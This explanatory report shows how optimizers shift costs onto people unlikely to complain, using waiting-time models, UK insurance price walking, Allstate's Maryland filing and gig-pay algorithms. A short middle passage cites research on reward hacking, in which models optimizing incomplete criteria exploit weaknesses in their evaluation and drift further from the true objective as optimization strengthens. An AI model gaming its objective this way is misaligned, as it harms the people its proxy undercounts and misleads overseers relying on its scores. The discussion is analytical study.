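# How optimizing systems shift costs onto people who are unlikely to complain

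## Why an optimizer loads costs onto people who do not object

An optimizer is any system, human-run or automated, that picks actions to score as high as possible on a stated objective. An insurer's pricing model is an optimizer, and so is a call centre whose managers earn a bonus for keeping complaints down. The choices these systems make impose burdens on people, such as a higher price, unpaid time, a longer wait or a wrongful refusal. Often some burden is unavoidable. A clinic with one doctor and forty patients has to keep some of them waiting, but it can choose which ones.

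In many systems, nobody directly decides who will bear the burdens. The system has a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what its designers want, and this is often a low number of complaints, cancellations or appeals. These are easy to count but are a poor measure of burdens, because people differ in how much they will put up with before they act. An optimizer with such a target will tend to put the burden on the people who put up with the most. In price walking, for example, an insurer raises a customer's price at each renewal because the customer is unlikely to switch.

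### Exit, voice and loyalty

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which asks what people do when a firm, an organization or a state gets worse. They can leave, as when a customer shops elsewhere, an employee quits or a citizen emigrates. Hirschman called this exit. Or they can stay and complain, which he called voice and which covers everything from grumbling to riots. Departures show the organization that something is wrong, while complaints usually include a reason. Hirschman assumed that people gave up little by leaving, unless loyalty held them back, whereas complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money. He thought people complain less when it is easier to leave.

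In his scheme, loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. He expected loyal members to speak up instead, particularly when they thought it would work. Later critics objected that loyalty can just as well keep people silent. It often does at work, because a manager may see an employee who raises a grievance as disloyal.

One of Hirschman's examples is a publicly funded school in decline. The parents who care most about quality, and can pay, move their children to private schools. Many of those who remain notice the decline but cannot afford to leave. The school has lost the parents best able to point out where it was failing, so further decline may well provoke less protest. Hirschman also expected managers who heard complaints to look for the cause and try to remedy it. For an optimizer scored on complaints, it is easier to leave the fault in place and move its effects to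 someone who will not complain.

A person's slack is the extra burden they will bear before complaining, leaving or appealing. Their complaint propensity is the probability that they object to a burden of a given size. A system cannot observe slack directly, but it can estimate complaint propensity from past behaviour. A person with a lot of slack will have a low complaint propensity. A quiet party is a person or group with low complaint propensity who is also unlikely to leave.

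It is hard to measure from outside how likely people are to complain, because someone who doesn't report a problem leaves the same record as someone who has none. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) examined this using data from New York City's 311 service, through which residents report faults such as broken boilers. It found that the propensity to complain varied with residents' characteristics and their neighbourhoods, but it had no independent record of actual conditions to check this against.

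*Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) goes further, using some 1.6 million heating and hot water complaints from October 2010 to May 2018. Its model uses features of the building, such as its age and boiler type, to predict whether the heating fails, and the neighbourhood's social and economic make-up to predict whether a tenant calls when it does. Separating the two makes it possible to estimate how many failures went unreported in each area, but the estimate depends on how well they are separated. If landlords in some districts neglect boilers in ways that building records miss, the model will attribute the extra calls to a greater readiness to complain and underestimate the number of unreported failures there. The paper also takes buildings with at least one complaint and compares the number of calls from each with the number from buildings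 of similar size whose problems lasted about as long. Both methods found under-reporting in much the same neighbourhoods.

The city inspects residential buildings mainly after a complaint, so a cold flat whose tenant does not call is likely to stay cold longer.

### Two customers and 100 minutes

Suppose a service has to impose 100 minutes of waiting on two customers, A and B, and can divide the minutes as it likes. It counts only complaints. Each minute adds 0.004 to the probability that A complains and 0.001 to the probability that B does. Equivalently, A's slack, the wait A will tolerate before complaining, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 250 minutes, and B's anywhere between 0 and 1,000.

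Suppose a service must divide 100 minutes of waiting between two customers, and each minute adds 0.004 expected complaints if A waits and 0.001 if B waits. If each waits 50 minutes, the expected number of complaints is 50 × 0.004 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.25. If B waits all 100 minutes, it is 100 × 0.001 = 0.10, which is 60% lower even though the total wait is the same. Every minute moved from A to B lowers the expected number by 0.003, so the service minimizes expected complaints by making B do all the waiting.

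The outcome is this lopsided because the probability of a complaint rises in a straight line with the wait. Many people tolerate a short wait but lose patience faster as it gets longer. We can model this by making the probability rise with the square of the wait, at 0.00008 times the square for A and 0.00002 times the square for B. Both are then exactly as likely to complain at 50 minutes as before. If A waits *a* minutes, the expected number of complaints is 0.00008*a*² + 0.00002(100 − *a*)². This is lowest where an extra minute would add the same number of complaints whichever customer waited it, so 0.00016*a* = 0.00004(100 − *a*). A therefore waits 20 minutes and B waits 80, and expected complaints are 0.16, 36% below the even split.

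| A waits | B waits | Expected complaints, straight line | Expected complaints, square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

B gets the larger share of the waiting in every version, but how much larger depends on how steeply the probability of a complaint rises with the wait. With the same four-to-one ratio between the two coefficients, A waits about 6 minutes and B about 94 if the probability rises with the power 1.5 of the wait. If it rises with the cube, A waits 33 minutes and B waits 67.

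Adding total waiting time to the objective would change nothing, since the total is 100 minutes under every split. Only a measure that gives extra weight to long waits would detect the harm. If hardship grows with the square of the wait, the even split produces 5,000 units of hardship, the 20–80 split produces 6,800, and giving B all 100 minutes produces 10,000. Compared with the even split, the 20–80 split reduces complaints by 36% but increases hardship by the same percentage.

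A customer who rarely complains is still fairly safe from this kind of optimizer if they readily leave. Suppose, in the straight-line case, that the service counts a lost customer as equal to one complaint, and that B leaves with probability 0.004 per minute of waiting while A never leaves. Each minute then adds 0.005 to the expected number of complaints and lost customers if B waits and 0.004 if A waits, so the optimizer gives the whole wait to A.

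### How it happens without anyone intending it

The service can shift the wait onto B without anyone there intending it or knowing that B is patient. Suppose it starts from the even split, tries small changes and keeps whichever one lowers the number of complaints. In the straight-line case, giving A 40 minutes and B 60 yields 0.22 expected complaints, and the reverse yields 0.28. The service keeps the first split and repeats the process from there. After five such steps, B has all 100 minutes, and a manager reading the monthly figures sees that complaints have fallen. About 1,800 pairs of customers under each split would be enough to put the difference between the even split's 0.25 and 0.22 two standard errors from zero. The service also needs a recorded feature that separates customers like B from customers like A, such as the number of years since they joined.

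*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) makes the same point about machine learning in general: a model can exploit weaknesses in its evaluation without deliberate deception, just by optimizing an incomplete criterion. In the paper's example, a driving model trained to imitate human drivers can improve its average score by predicting routine trajectories on wide roads slightly better, even as it gets worse at handling hazards that are too rare to affect the average much. A heavy burden on a few silent customers can similarly go unnoticed in an overall complaint rate.

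Commercial AI assistants have objectives of this kind. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for well-being, nearly every optimization loop in the industry centres on engagement-like measures for each user, and developers leave effects on the population to later audits. A system that adapts to each person could learn what hurts that person, but according to *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026), users may meet the same harm repeatedly before the system adapts to them. People whose views match the system's defaults have little to correct, while everyone else has to keep intervening, with no guarantee that it will help. The burden of objecting therefore falls most heavily on people whom the system already serves badly.

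Stronger optimization seems to make the problem worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments by Gao and colleagues on reward models, programs that predict how people would rate an AI model's answers. As optimization got stronger, the gap between the predicted rating and the true objective grew along a predictable curve. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slowed the growth, but each round helped less than the one before. The same curve may not hold for waiting rooms. Still, a manager who adjusts a rota by hand may never discover which customers will tolerate worse service, while a system that tries thousands of variations probably will.

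### When an objective leaves something out

There is a theorem behind this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about *L* attributes of the world and a machine whose proxy objective mentions only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The designer's utility rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for the same resources. Formally, a state of the world *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a continuous function that increases in each attribute. Once the limit binds, more of one attribute means less of another.
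- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy rises with each attribute that it mentions, ignores the rest and never changes, and the machine pushes it as high as the resources allow.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the score, so the process would not have settled.

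Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad, because some floors are tolerable. Their second theorem gives a condition under which it can be arbitrarily bad. For any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, for any level of utility, however low, optimization is certain to bring the designer down to that level or below it if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general. Diminishing returns help to satisfy it, because trades that are worthwhile at first eventually stop being worthwhile.

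Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer values the sum of the four, but their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy counts only those two. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero. The best state for the designer has all four at 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing the proxy raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero. This raises the proxy from 10 to about 14.1 and lowers the designer's total from 20 to the same 14.1.

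To apply the theorem to the two customers, we can treat each one's free time as an attribute. If B never complained, a count of complaints would leave out B's time entirely, and B would get all 100 minutes in both the squared and straight-line versions. But B does complain occasionally, so the count includes B's time at a quarter of the weight of A's, a case the theorem does not strictly cover. The philosophical objection to the theorem is similar. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report that Neth, reviewing the theorem in 2026, found it insightful but thought it considered too few kinds of proxy, since a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the values it stands for.

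Cross and colleagues try to fill this gap. They find a condition under which even a proxy that depends on every attribute can be catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimization drives the true value to its minimum. In a simpler model, a machine controls two railway switches with four possible settings. It rates three of them exactly as people do but wrongly rates the fourth, a collision, above the rest, so enough optimization leads to the collision. These results establish that a harmful proxy can pass a given check, but not how often one will. The waiting example is milder, since in the squared version B loses 30 minutes because of its low weight, rather than the full 50.

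Another limit, which matters more for customers and workers, is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model only one person's values and leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Treating A's time and B's time as two attributes therefore assumes a designer who cares about both. If the designer is content to let B wait, the objective omits nothing the designer values, and the fault lies with the designer's aims.

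The same paper describes ways to avoid this problem, such as holding the omitted attributes constant or having a person revise the proxy as conditions change. Revision works only if that person can see the true state of the world, and a manager who relies on complaints will hear mostly about A.

### Externalities, discrimination and deception

A factory that saves money on filters sends smoke over the houses downwind. Economists call this cost an externality because it falls on people outside the bargain between the factory and its buyers. The wind carries the smoke to the same houses whether or not the residents complain. An optimizer, by contrast, often shifts costs onto its own customers or workers, and those less willing to object bear more. One can test for this by changing only their willingness to object. In the squared version of the waiting example, if B becomes as quick to complain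 as A, the waits return to 50 minutes each. The categories do overlap, since a company that picks a factory site because the residents rarely protest both creates an externality and exploits slack.

Discrimination against a protected group sorts people by who they are. A landlord who turns away every applicant of one religion, even those certain to sue, is discriminating and accepts extra trouble to do it. But A and B could share an age, sex, religion and income and still wait 20 and 80 minutes because they differ in tolerance. An auditor who compared average waits by sex or religion might find no difference. However, tolerance and group membership can be correlated. Boxer and colleagues found that readiness to report a cold flat in New York varies with the make-up of the neighbourhood, so inspecting mainly where tenants call can leave some groups colder than others, even though group membership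 plays no part in the procedure. To distinguish discrimination from sorting by tolerance, an auditor would have to compare people from the same group who differ in how readily they complain, and people from different groups who complain equally readily.

Deception works through a false belief. An insurer deceives a long-standing customer if it says that nobody pays less while charging new customers less for the same cover. The service in the example need not tell B anything untrue. It could post a notice explaining that patient customers wait longer, and B might read it and keep waiting because there is no other provider or because B dislikes making a fuss. Honesty would help customers who stay quiet only because they do not know how others are treated. To help B, who would know and wait anyway, the service would have to change how it divides the minutes.

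## Measuring the loyalty penalty in insurance prices

Insurance is one of the easier places to measure shifted costs because an insurer estimates what each customer is likely to cost before setting a price. Anyone who can see both figures can work out how much the insurer has added. The loyalty penalty is the extra amount a long-standing customer pays compared with a new customer who costs the same to serve. Insurers usually charge it through price walking, which means raising the price at each renewal.

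### How an insurer sets a renewal price

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers in the UK, studied how they price home and motor cover and published its final report in September 2020. Its interim report, *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), describes the method in detail. A price consists of the expected cost of claims, the insurer's expenses and a margin.

Insurers estimated claims from risk factors such as the policyholder's age or whether the house had a smoke detector. A retention model then predicted how the chance of renewal changed with the price. Insurers kept these predictions up to date by testing small price changes and watching how many customers left. They also used information with no obvious connection to risk, such as where a customer shopped, which web browser they used and what time of day they bought the policy. Finally, insurers set the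 margin, which could differ between customers. Only one firm in the FCA's sample applied the same margin to all its business.

A standard formula from economics gives a simplified version of that last step. A customer costs *c* to cover, including expenses, and renews with probability *R* at price *p*, so the insurer's expected profit is (*p* − *c*) × *R*. Adding £1 to the price earns another £1 if the customer stays, but it also raises the risk of losing the whole margin, *p* − *c*. Profit is highest where the two effects cancel out. Let *e* be the customer's price sensitivity, the percentage by which the chance of renewal falls when the price rises by 1%. The condition is then (*p* − *c*)/*p* = 1/*e*, which rearranges to:

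*p* = *c* × *e*/(*e* − 1)

In this example, two customers each cost the insurer £300. One compares quotes every year and has an *e* of 11, so the insurer's best price is 300 × 11/10 = £330. The other rarely compares quotes and has an *e* of 4, so the best price is 300 × 4/3 = £400. The second customer has more slack and pays £70 more for the same risk. The price climbs faster as sensitivity falls, reaching £450 when *e* is 3 and £600 when it is 2. When *e* is 1 or below, the formula sets no upper limit. In practice, customers become more sensitive when prices get very high, and most firms in the FCA's sample also used some form of cap.

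The formula treats each renewal as a single sale, but most of the insurers also estimated a customer's lifetime value, the profit they expected over all the years the customer stayed. If an insurer expects £60 of later profit from a customer who accepts this year's offer, it can act as though that customer cost £240 instead of £300. With an *e* of 11, the best price becomes 240 × 11/10 = £264, which is £36 below cost. The FCA found that new customers sometimes paid less than they cost. Insurers recovered the loss at later renewals, and many kept raising the margin after that.

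An insurer with a retention model sorts people by tolerance on purpose, unlike the waiting service, which comes to burden its patient customers unintentionally. The insurer can still be surprised by who ends up paying. A few firms reviewed their pricing factors, found some that unintentionally tracked vulnerability, and changed or dropped them. Others were poorly placed to notice, because most of the information that reached pricing committees and boards about the treatment of customers concerned complaints, claims and service feedback. Customers who overpay without knowing it will hardly appear in any of these.

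### A complaint on behalf of people who had not complained

In Britain, certain consumer organizations that think a market is significantly harming consumers can submit a super-complaint, which obliges a regulator to investigate. The advice charity Citizens Advice submitted one to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 28 September 2018, its first in seven years. The charity's *Excessive prices for disengaged consumers* argues that loyal customers were paying too much for mobile phones, broadband, savings accounts, home insurance and mortgages, and that many did not know it. When it announced the complaint, Citizens Advice put the total overpayment at over £4 billion a year and the average penalty at £877 a year.

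The CMA published *Tackling the loyalty penalty* in December 2018. According to its annexes, about 20% of home insurance customers switched each year, while 31% had renewed with the same insurer at least five times. Some stayed because they underestimated what they could save or overestimated how long switching would take. The CMA recommended that the FCA look for ways to tackle price walking in home insurance. The FCA had already found in its own review that long-standing customers paid higher prices, and it had begun its market study in October.

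### Comparing margins at equal risk

Comparing what new and long-standing customers pay can completely miss a loyalty penalty in motor insurance, because drivers who have stayed for years tend to be cheaper to insure. If a new customer who costs £420 to insure and a loyal one who costs £330 both pay £480, the insurer adds £60 to the new customer's cost and £150 to the loyal customer's.

| | New customer | Loyal customer |
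|---|---|---|
| Price | £480 | £480 |
| Expected cost | £420 | £330 |
| Margin | £60 | £150 |
| Margin as a share of price | 12.5% | 31.3% |
| Price with a £60 margin | £480 | £390 |

The loyal customer's penalty is £90 a year.

Before the FCA banned price walking in 2022, margins on British motor insurance rose with tenure, the number of years a customer had stayed, while average prices hardly changed. From 2019 to 2021, new customers paid £458 on average and existing ones £437 (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*), so someone looking only at prices might have concluded that loyal drivers were getting a small discount.

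The FCA defined a policy's margin as the premium minus the expected cost of claims, divided by the premium. Expected claims are a better basis than actual claims because whether a particular driver crashes this year is largely luck, and the insurer set the price without knowing it. To measure price walking, Chan and colleagues grouped policies by insurer, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. Within each group, they regressed margin on tenure, controlling for other policy and customer characteristics. The result, which they call the price-walking coefficient, is the average increase in margin for each extra year of tenure. With a coefficient of 2 percentage points, for instance, a customer in their sixth year would typically have a margin 10 points higher than a similar customer in their first.

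The coefficient can be misleading, partly because the FCA's margin subtracts claims but not the cost of serving the customer. Suppose two customers each have expected claims of £300, but serving one online costs £40 and serving the other by telephone costs £70. An insurer that wants £30 of profit from each will charge £370 and £400. Their measured margins are 19% and 25%, even though the insurer earns the same profit from each. Chan and colleagues point out that customers who prefer the telephone may be older and may also belong to the groups that price walking hit hardest, so the effect of higher service costs is easy to confuse with that of price walking.

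A smaller problem is that percentage margins can differ even when two customers pay the same amount above cost. If the insurer in the table charged both customers £60 above cost, the margin would be 12.5% for the new customer and 15.4% for the loyal one, because the loyal customer's price is lower. An auditor should therefore calculate the margin in pounds as well.

Controlling for too many factors can hide part of the penalty. At least one insurer found that auto-renewal predicted willingness to pay, and charged higher margins to customers whose policies renewed automatically. A regression that compares only customers with the same auto-renewal setting will miss that extra charge. It makes sense to run the regression both with and without any factor that predicts whether customers stay but has little to do with risk.

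The average margin can rise with tenure even if the margin on each individual policy stays the same. Customers who care little about price may choose an expensive policy at the start and then stay, so they make up a larger share of long-standing customers. To check for this, the FCA followed the same policies from one year to the next. It found that margins rose on average over the first five renewals and changed little after that.

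This measurement depends on the insurer's own estimates of claims. Several firms told Chan and colleagues that they had changed their estimation methods between 2019 and 2024, which makes margins from different years hard to compare. If an insurer overestimated its loyal customers' risk, the penalty would also look smaller than it was, so an auditor needs to compare expected claims with actual claims for each tenure group.

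### What the market study found

For the market study, the FCA collected policy records for 2014 to 2018 from 24 insurers and intermediaries that set prices. The records covered more than two million home policies and nearly four million motor policies, most of them observed in more than one year. The FCA also surveyed thousands of customers and matched some of their answers to their policies, so it could compare what people believed about their deal with what their insurer earned from it.

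Average margins were 38% in home insurance and 24% in motor. After controlling for other characteristics, the FCA estimated that margins on customers who had stayed more than ten years were about 32 percentage points higher than margins on new customers in home insurance, and 25 points higher in motor.

To count the people affected, the FCA first worked out the price each customer would pay at the average margin, given their risk. It called a price high if it was at least 50% above that level and very high if it was at least double. For example, the average margin on a combined buildings and contents policy was 30%, so a customer with expected claims of £140 would pay £200. For that customer, £300 would count as high and £400 as very high.

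On this measure, about 6 million policyholders paid high or very high prices in 2018, 4 million of them in home insurance and 2 million in motor. If they had paid the average for their risk, they would have saved £1.2 billion that year, or roughly £200 each. The final report of the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* confirmed the key findings.

The £1.2 billion covers a single year, and some of those customers had paid a cheap introductory price earlier. A ban might save customers less than that, because insurers that had to cut these prices could raise others. But the figure also leaves out everyone who paid, say, 30% too much.

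Tenure was one of the main influences on margins but a poor guide to who paid the most. Among customers paying high or very high prices, about a quarter of those with home insurance and nearly half of those with motor insurance had been with their insurer for less than four years. An auditor who looked only at customers who had stayed for at least ten years would miss them. Where the retention model's predictions are available, a more direct test would be whether margins rise with the predicted chance of renewal.

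Older people were overrepresented among those paying high prices for home insurance, mostly because they had stayed with their insurer longer. The FCA found no consistent evidence that they paid more than younger customers who had stayed as long. On combined home policies, insurers earned higher margins from people with incomes below £30,000 than from people with higher incomes. One in three of the surveyed customers who paid high prices showed at least one sign of vulnerability, such as poor health or little ability to absorb a financial shock. But the FCA did not find any of the four kinds of vulnerability it asked about to be consistently more common among high payers.

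Customers' knowledge of the market mattered more. The FCA classed 55% of home insurance customers as possibly unaware of how competitive their price was. Margins on these customers were 6 percentage points higher than on other home customers, while the equivalent gap in motor insurance was only 1 point. Up to 69% of the home customers paying the highest margins were in this possibly unaware group. Another group of home customers knew they could find a better deal but had decided it was not worth the hassle. Their median margin was 14 points above that of customers who believed they had one of the lowest prices available.

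The FCA also asked people how much money would make up for the effort of searching and switching. The average answer was £38 a year for home insurance and £42 for motor. People who gave higher figures did not pay higher margins, though the FCA admits that such costs are difficult to estimate.

### Auto-renewal and the telephone

Every insurer in the sample offered auto-renewal, usually as the default. This helps protect drivers who forget to renew from driving uninsured, which is illegal. But in most cases customers had to telephone to cancel auto-renewal, even if they had bought the policy online. Some insurers prominently told customers in renewal notices that they didn't need to do anything if their details had not changed.

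In home insurance, insurers earned higher margins on customers with auto-renewal, and these customers were much less likely to leave. The FCA found neither pattern in motor insurance. Less active customers may be less likely to turn auto-renewal off, so the link in home insurance does not show how much of the difference the telephone call caused.

Complaining about the price often worked. Of the survey respondents who tried to negotiate, 60% said they got a lower price for the same cover. In the motor policy data, a negotiated discount cut the margin by about 5 percentage points. Some insurers told the FCA that unhappy customers could call and negotiate, but none of the renewal documents the FCA reviewed mentioned this.

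### The economics of captive customers

In economics, a captive customer is one who considers buying from only one seller. *Discriminating Against Captive Customers* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2018) examines whether consumers as a whole lose when sellers can charge captive customers more.

In a simple model, two insurers have 20 captive customers each, and another 60 customers shop around for the cheaper offer. Cover costs £300 and nobody will pay more than £500. If the insurers can tell who is captive, the 40 captives pay £500 and competition drives the shoppers' price down to £300, so the average is £380. If each insurer has to offer everyone the same price, it must choose between a high price that profits from its captives and a lower one that could win the shoppers. Prices then vary unpredictably between £350 and £500. The average paid is still £380, but captives pay about £392 on average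 and shoppers about £372.

The result changes if one insurer has all 40 captives. Under a single price, it has little reason to compete for shoppers, because any cut would also go to its captives. Its rival can then charge more too, and the average price rises to £428. Allowing price discrimination brings the average back down to £380, although the captives pay £500 again.

In these examples everyone buys one policy whatever the price, which is roughly true of compulsory insurance. When people buy less as the price rises, price discrimination makes consumers worse off overall if the sellers have similar numbers of captives, because captives lose more than shoppers gain. Both cases assume that sellers know exactly who is captive. A retention model can only estimate this, and Armstrong and Vickers show that an imperfect signal can raise profits and leave consumers worse off.

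The model also leaves out the cost of winning customers. The FCA estimated that insurers and others in the supply chain spent £2.3 billion a year on attracting new business, including advertising and commissions. Some of what loyal customers overpaid funded discounts for new customers, but some of it paid for attracting them. This may be why the FCA found large penalties but no evidence of excessive profits overall.

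### Price optimization in the United States

American insurers and regulators use the term "price optimization" for setting individual prices by factors other than risk. Most states require premiums to reflect expected losses and expenses, so that two drivers with the same risk pay about the same. According to Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026), Maryland became the first state to declare the practice illegal, in October 2014, and at least 18 states and the District of Columbia have now banned it.

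Retention models normally estimate how likely a customer is to leave. The model described in Maryland's bulletin also took into account whether a policyholder had ever complained to the insurer. A complaint suggested that the person would not accept an increase, so they could get a lower premium than someone with the same risk who had never complained.

The most detailed public evidence concerns Allstate, one of the country's largest car insurers. In 2013 it told Maryland's regulators that, according to a new risk model, nearly all of its 93,000 customers there were paying the wrong price. It proposed to move them gradually towards the new prices, at a pace that depended partly on a retention model. The Markup (2020), a news organization that investigates technology, analysed the filing with the consumer group Consumer Reports. For each of 92,792 policies, they had the current price, the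 price indicated by the new risk model and the price Allstate proposed to charge.

The Markup (2020) shows how much price increases depended on what people already paid. Among customers due a large increase, those paying more than about $1,884 for six months faced a rise of up to 20%, while the limit for most others was about 5%. For two 32-year-old men in the same county, premiums needed to rise by about 22% to match their risk. The man paying $2,617 would have had a 20% increase, and the man paying $814 a 4.8% increase. Consumer Reports (2020) quotes the investigation's description of the result as a "suckers list" of big spenders.

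Allstate's own estimates of risk complicate that description. Two 42-year-old women in Baltimore County each needed an increase of about $1,166 to match their estimated risk. Allstate proposed raising one woman's price of $3,611 by $706 and the other's price of $1,885 by $86. This would have treated them unequally, but both would still have paid less than their risk indicated, the first by about $460 and the second by about $1,080.

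The overcharging is clearer among the 52.5% of customers who were paying too much according to the new model. None of them would have received a discount of more than half a percent. They were owed a median of $150, and the median discount was $1.92. One man who was paying more than $7,500 for six months should have been paying about half that, but Allstate proposed a discount of $26.

Allstate said that its retention model was meant to keep customers from cancelling over sticker shock. That is a reason to phase in price increases but not decreases, since customers do not cancel because their price falls too fast. Allstate may have needed the smaller discounts to pay for the smaller increases. The company later told regulators in Georgia that its changes left total revenue the same and so did not harm customers. This may be true on average, but an average can hide harm to individual customers,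 such as the man who was paying double.

Maryland's regulator rejected the plan in May 2014 because it did not treat customers with similar risks equally. Allstate maintained that it had withdrawn the filing. In reply to the investigation, the company said that its rating plans complied with state law and that the Maryland proposal was meant to minimize disruption and offer competitive prices. It called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because Maryland customers never paid these prices, but did not dispute any specific part of the statistical analysis.

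The investigation does not establish a loyalty penalty in the strict sense. The retention model used the number of times a customer had renewed as one of its inputs, but The Markup's analysis had no data on how long each person had been with Allstate. Two years later, The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) reported an allegation of such a penalty. Allstate denied it, saying in a statement quoted by Adriano in *Insurance Business Magazine* that it had never used price optimization in California.

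At the time of the 2020 investigation, Allstate's plans in at least ten other states mentioned a retention model. The Markup and Consumer Reports could not test whether those models worked the same way, because of the hundreds of Allstate filings they reviewed, only Maryland's listed prices for each customer. That filing included them because Maryland regulators had asked for more than Allstate first provided.

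## Measuring shifted costs in gig pay and shift schedules

An insurer with a retention model charges more to customers who are likely to stay. Gig platforms, which hand out single jobs through an app, can similarly offer less to workers who are likely to accept. They make each worker a long series of small offers and can record every answer. They can also leave workers waiting unpaid between jobs, and shops do something similar when they change shifts at short notice. To measure these costs, an auditor needs to know what a worker earned and how much of the worker's time it took.

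### Setting pay by predicted acceptance

Suppose a trip is worth £20 to a platform, which has to pay a driver out of that. Each driver has a lowest acceptable pay. The platform does not know the exact figure, but for one driver it estimates that every amount from £4 to £14 is equally likely. If it offers *p* pounds, the driver accepts with probability (*p* − 4)/10 and the platform keeps 20 − *p*. Its expected profit is therefore:

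(20 − *p*) × (*p* − 4)/10

This is highest halfway between £4 and £20, so the best offer is £12. For a second driver, whose range runs from £10 to £20, the best offer is £15. The first driver has more slack and earns £3 less for the same trip. In this example, lowering the bottom of a driver's range by £1 lowers the best offer by 50p.

If the platform had to offer both drivers the same amount, it would do best with £13.50.

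| | Offer to first driver | Offer to second driver | Average profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized pay | £12, accepted 80% of the time | £15, accepted 50% of the time | £4.45 |
| Same pay for both | £13.50, accepted 95% of the time | £13.50, accepted 35% of the time | £4.23 |

Drivers accept 65% of offers under either policy, so passengers get the same number of trips. Personalized pay raises the platform's profit by about 5%, entirely by lowering average pay per completed trip from £13.50 to about £13.15. The second driver is better off under personalized pay, while the first is worse off.

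A platform can estimate these ranges from the offers a driver has taken and refused, but those choices don't show why a driver accepts low pay. The driver may already be heading that way, have rent due tomorrow, or be afraid to refuse. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they took unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A model trained on acceptances would classify those drivers as willing to take such rides.

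### What a platform gains by learning workers' preferences

*Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services* (Nouli, Parmentier and Schiffer, 2025) presents an algorithm that sets pay this way and measures how much it earned in simulations. The platform in the model offers one worker at a time a payment for every open job. Each job has a reward for the platform, a deadline and a penalty if nobody does it in time. The worker picks the best offer or rejects them all. Workers are more likely to accept a job if it is attractive or pays more, and a random term covers everything else that affects their choice.

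Under these assumptions, the best pay has an exact formula. The platform starts with the job's reward and subtracts the value of keeping the job open for a later worker. It then subtracts a margin, which is the same for every job on offer at that moment. If the job is about to expire, the platform adds the penalty it would owe if no one took the job. The margin grows as the jobs become more attractive to the worker, so the platform offers less to someone who likes the work more.

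The algorithm starts with no information about workers' preferences. It estimates them by making random offers of 40% to 85% of a job's reward and recording which ones workers accept.

One set of tests used requests from New York taxi records and simulated drivers. Nouli and colleagues scored each policy from 0, where the platform serves nobody and pays every penalty, to 100, where it does as well as if it had known every request and every worker's answer in advance. With drivers who cared little about location, the algorithm scored 92.6, while paying a fixed percentage of each job's reward scored 83.0. With drivers who cared strongly about location, the algorithm scored 85.3 and the fixed percentage scored 60.3.

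Most of this gain came from paying less. When location mattered little, both policies kept about 55% of drivers busy. The fixed percentage paid drivers an average of 9.8 units of money more than the typical minimum for the job, while the algorithm paid only 3.3 more. Nouli and colleagues call this excess overcompensation, though drivers might consider it decent pay.

They also simulated three groups of workers who needed different amounts of pay. An algorithm that modelled each group separately scored 89.5. When it treated all three as one population, it scored 75.5, below the fixed percentage's 79.2. A platform with a mixed workforce therefore has a strong incentive to sort its workers, but only if it can sort them well. The group that needed the least pay on average tended to get more than it required from the uniform offers used to collect the training data.

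If the algorithm overestimates the minimum pay workers will accept, it pays too much but still fills the jobs. If it badly underestimates that minimum, almost nobody accepts and the score can fall to around zero. This gives a platform some reason to pay more than its estimate of the minimum.

The simulated workers also have no memory. Each appears for a single step, answers and leaves, so nobody quits after a bad month or turns down jobs hoping to train the system to pay more. Real workers do both, so the gains could be smaller.

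### Algorithmic wage discrimination

The legal scholar Veena Dubal argues that ride-hailing companies already set pay in a similar way. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) draws on years of fieldwork among drivers in California. Algorithmic wage discrimination means paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using detailed data and formulas that keep changing. It includes deciding who gets which job, because a driver's hourly pay depends on those decisions as much as on the fare.

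Dubal traces the practice to the drivers' legal status. American courts treat control over how people work as the main sign of employment, so a company that wants to keep its drivers as independent contractors avoids ordering them where and when to work and steers them with money instead. Bonuses and surge multipliers, which raise pay when demand is high, can differ between two drivers in the same area at the same moment.

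Unpaid waiting is central to the argument. Drivers spend roughly 40% of their working time waiting for a fare, and Uber does not pay them for it. The company wants plenty of drivers on the road so that passengers get a car quickly, which gives it an incentive to lengthen each driver's wait up to the point where the driver would go home. Dubal suggests that Uber's software may predict how long a specific driver will wait, which would be a direct estimate of slack.

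California law allows companies to leave drivers' waiting time unpaid. Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020, guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage, but only from the moment they receive a job. If a driver spends 40% of their time on the app waiting, the guarantee comes to 72% of the minimum wage across all their hours (0.6 × 120%).

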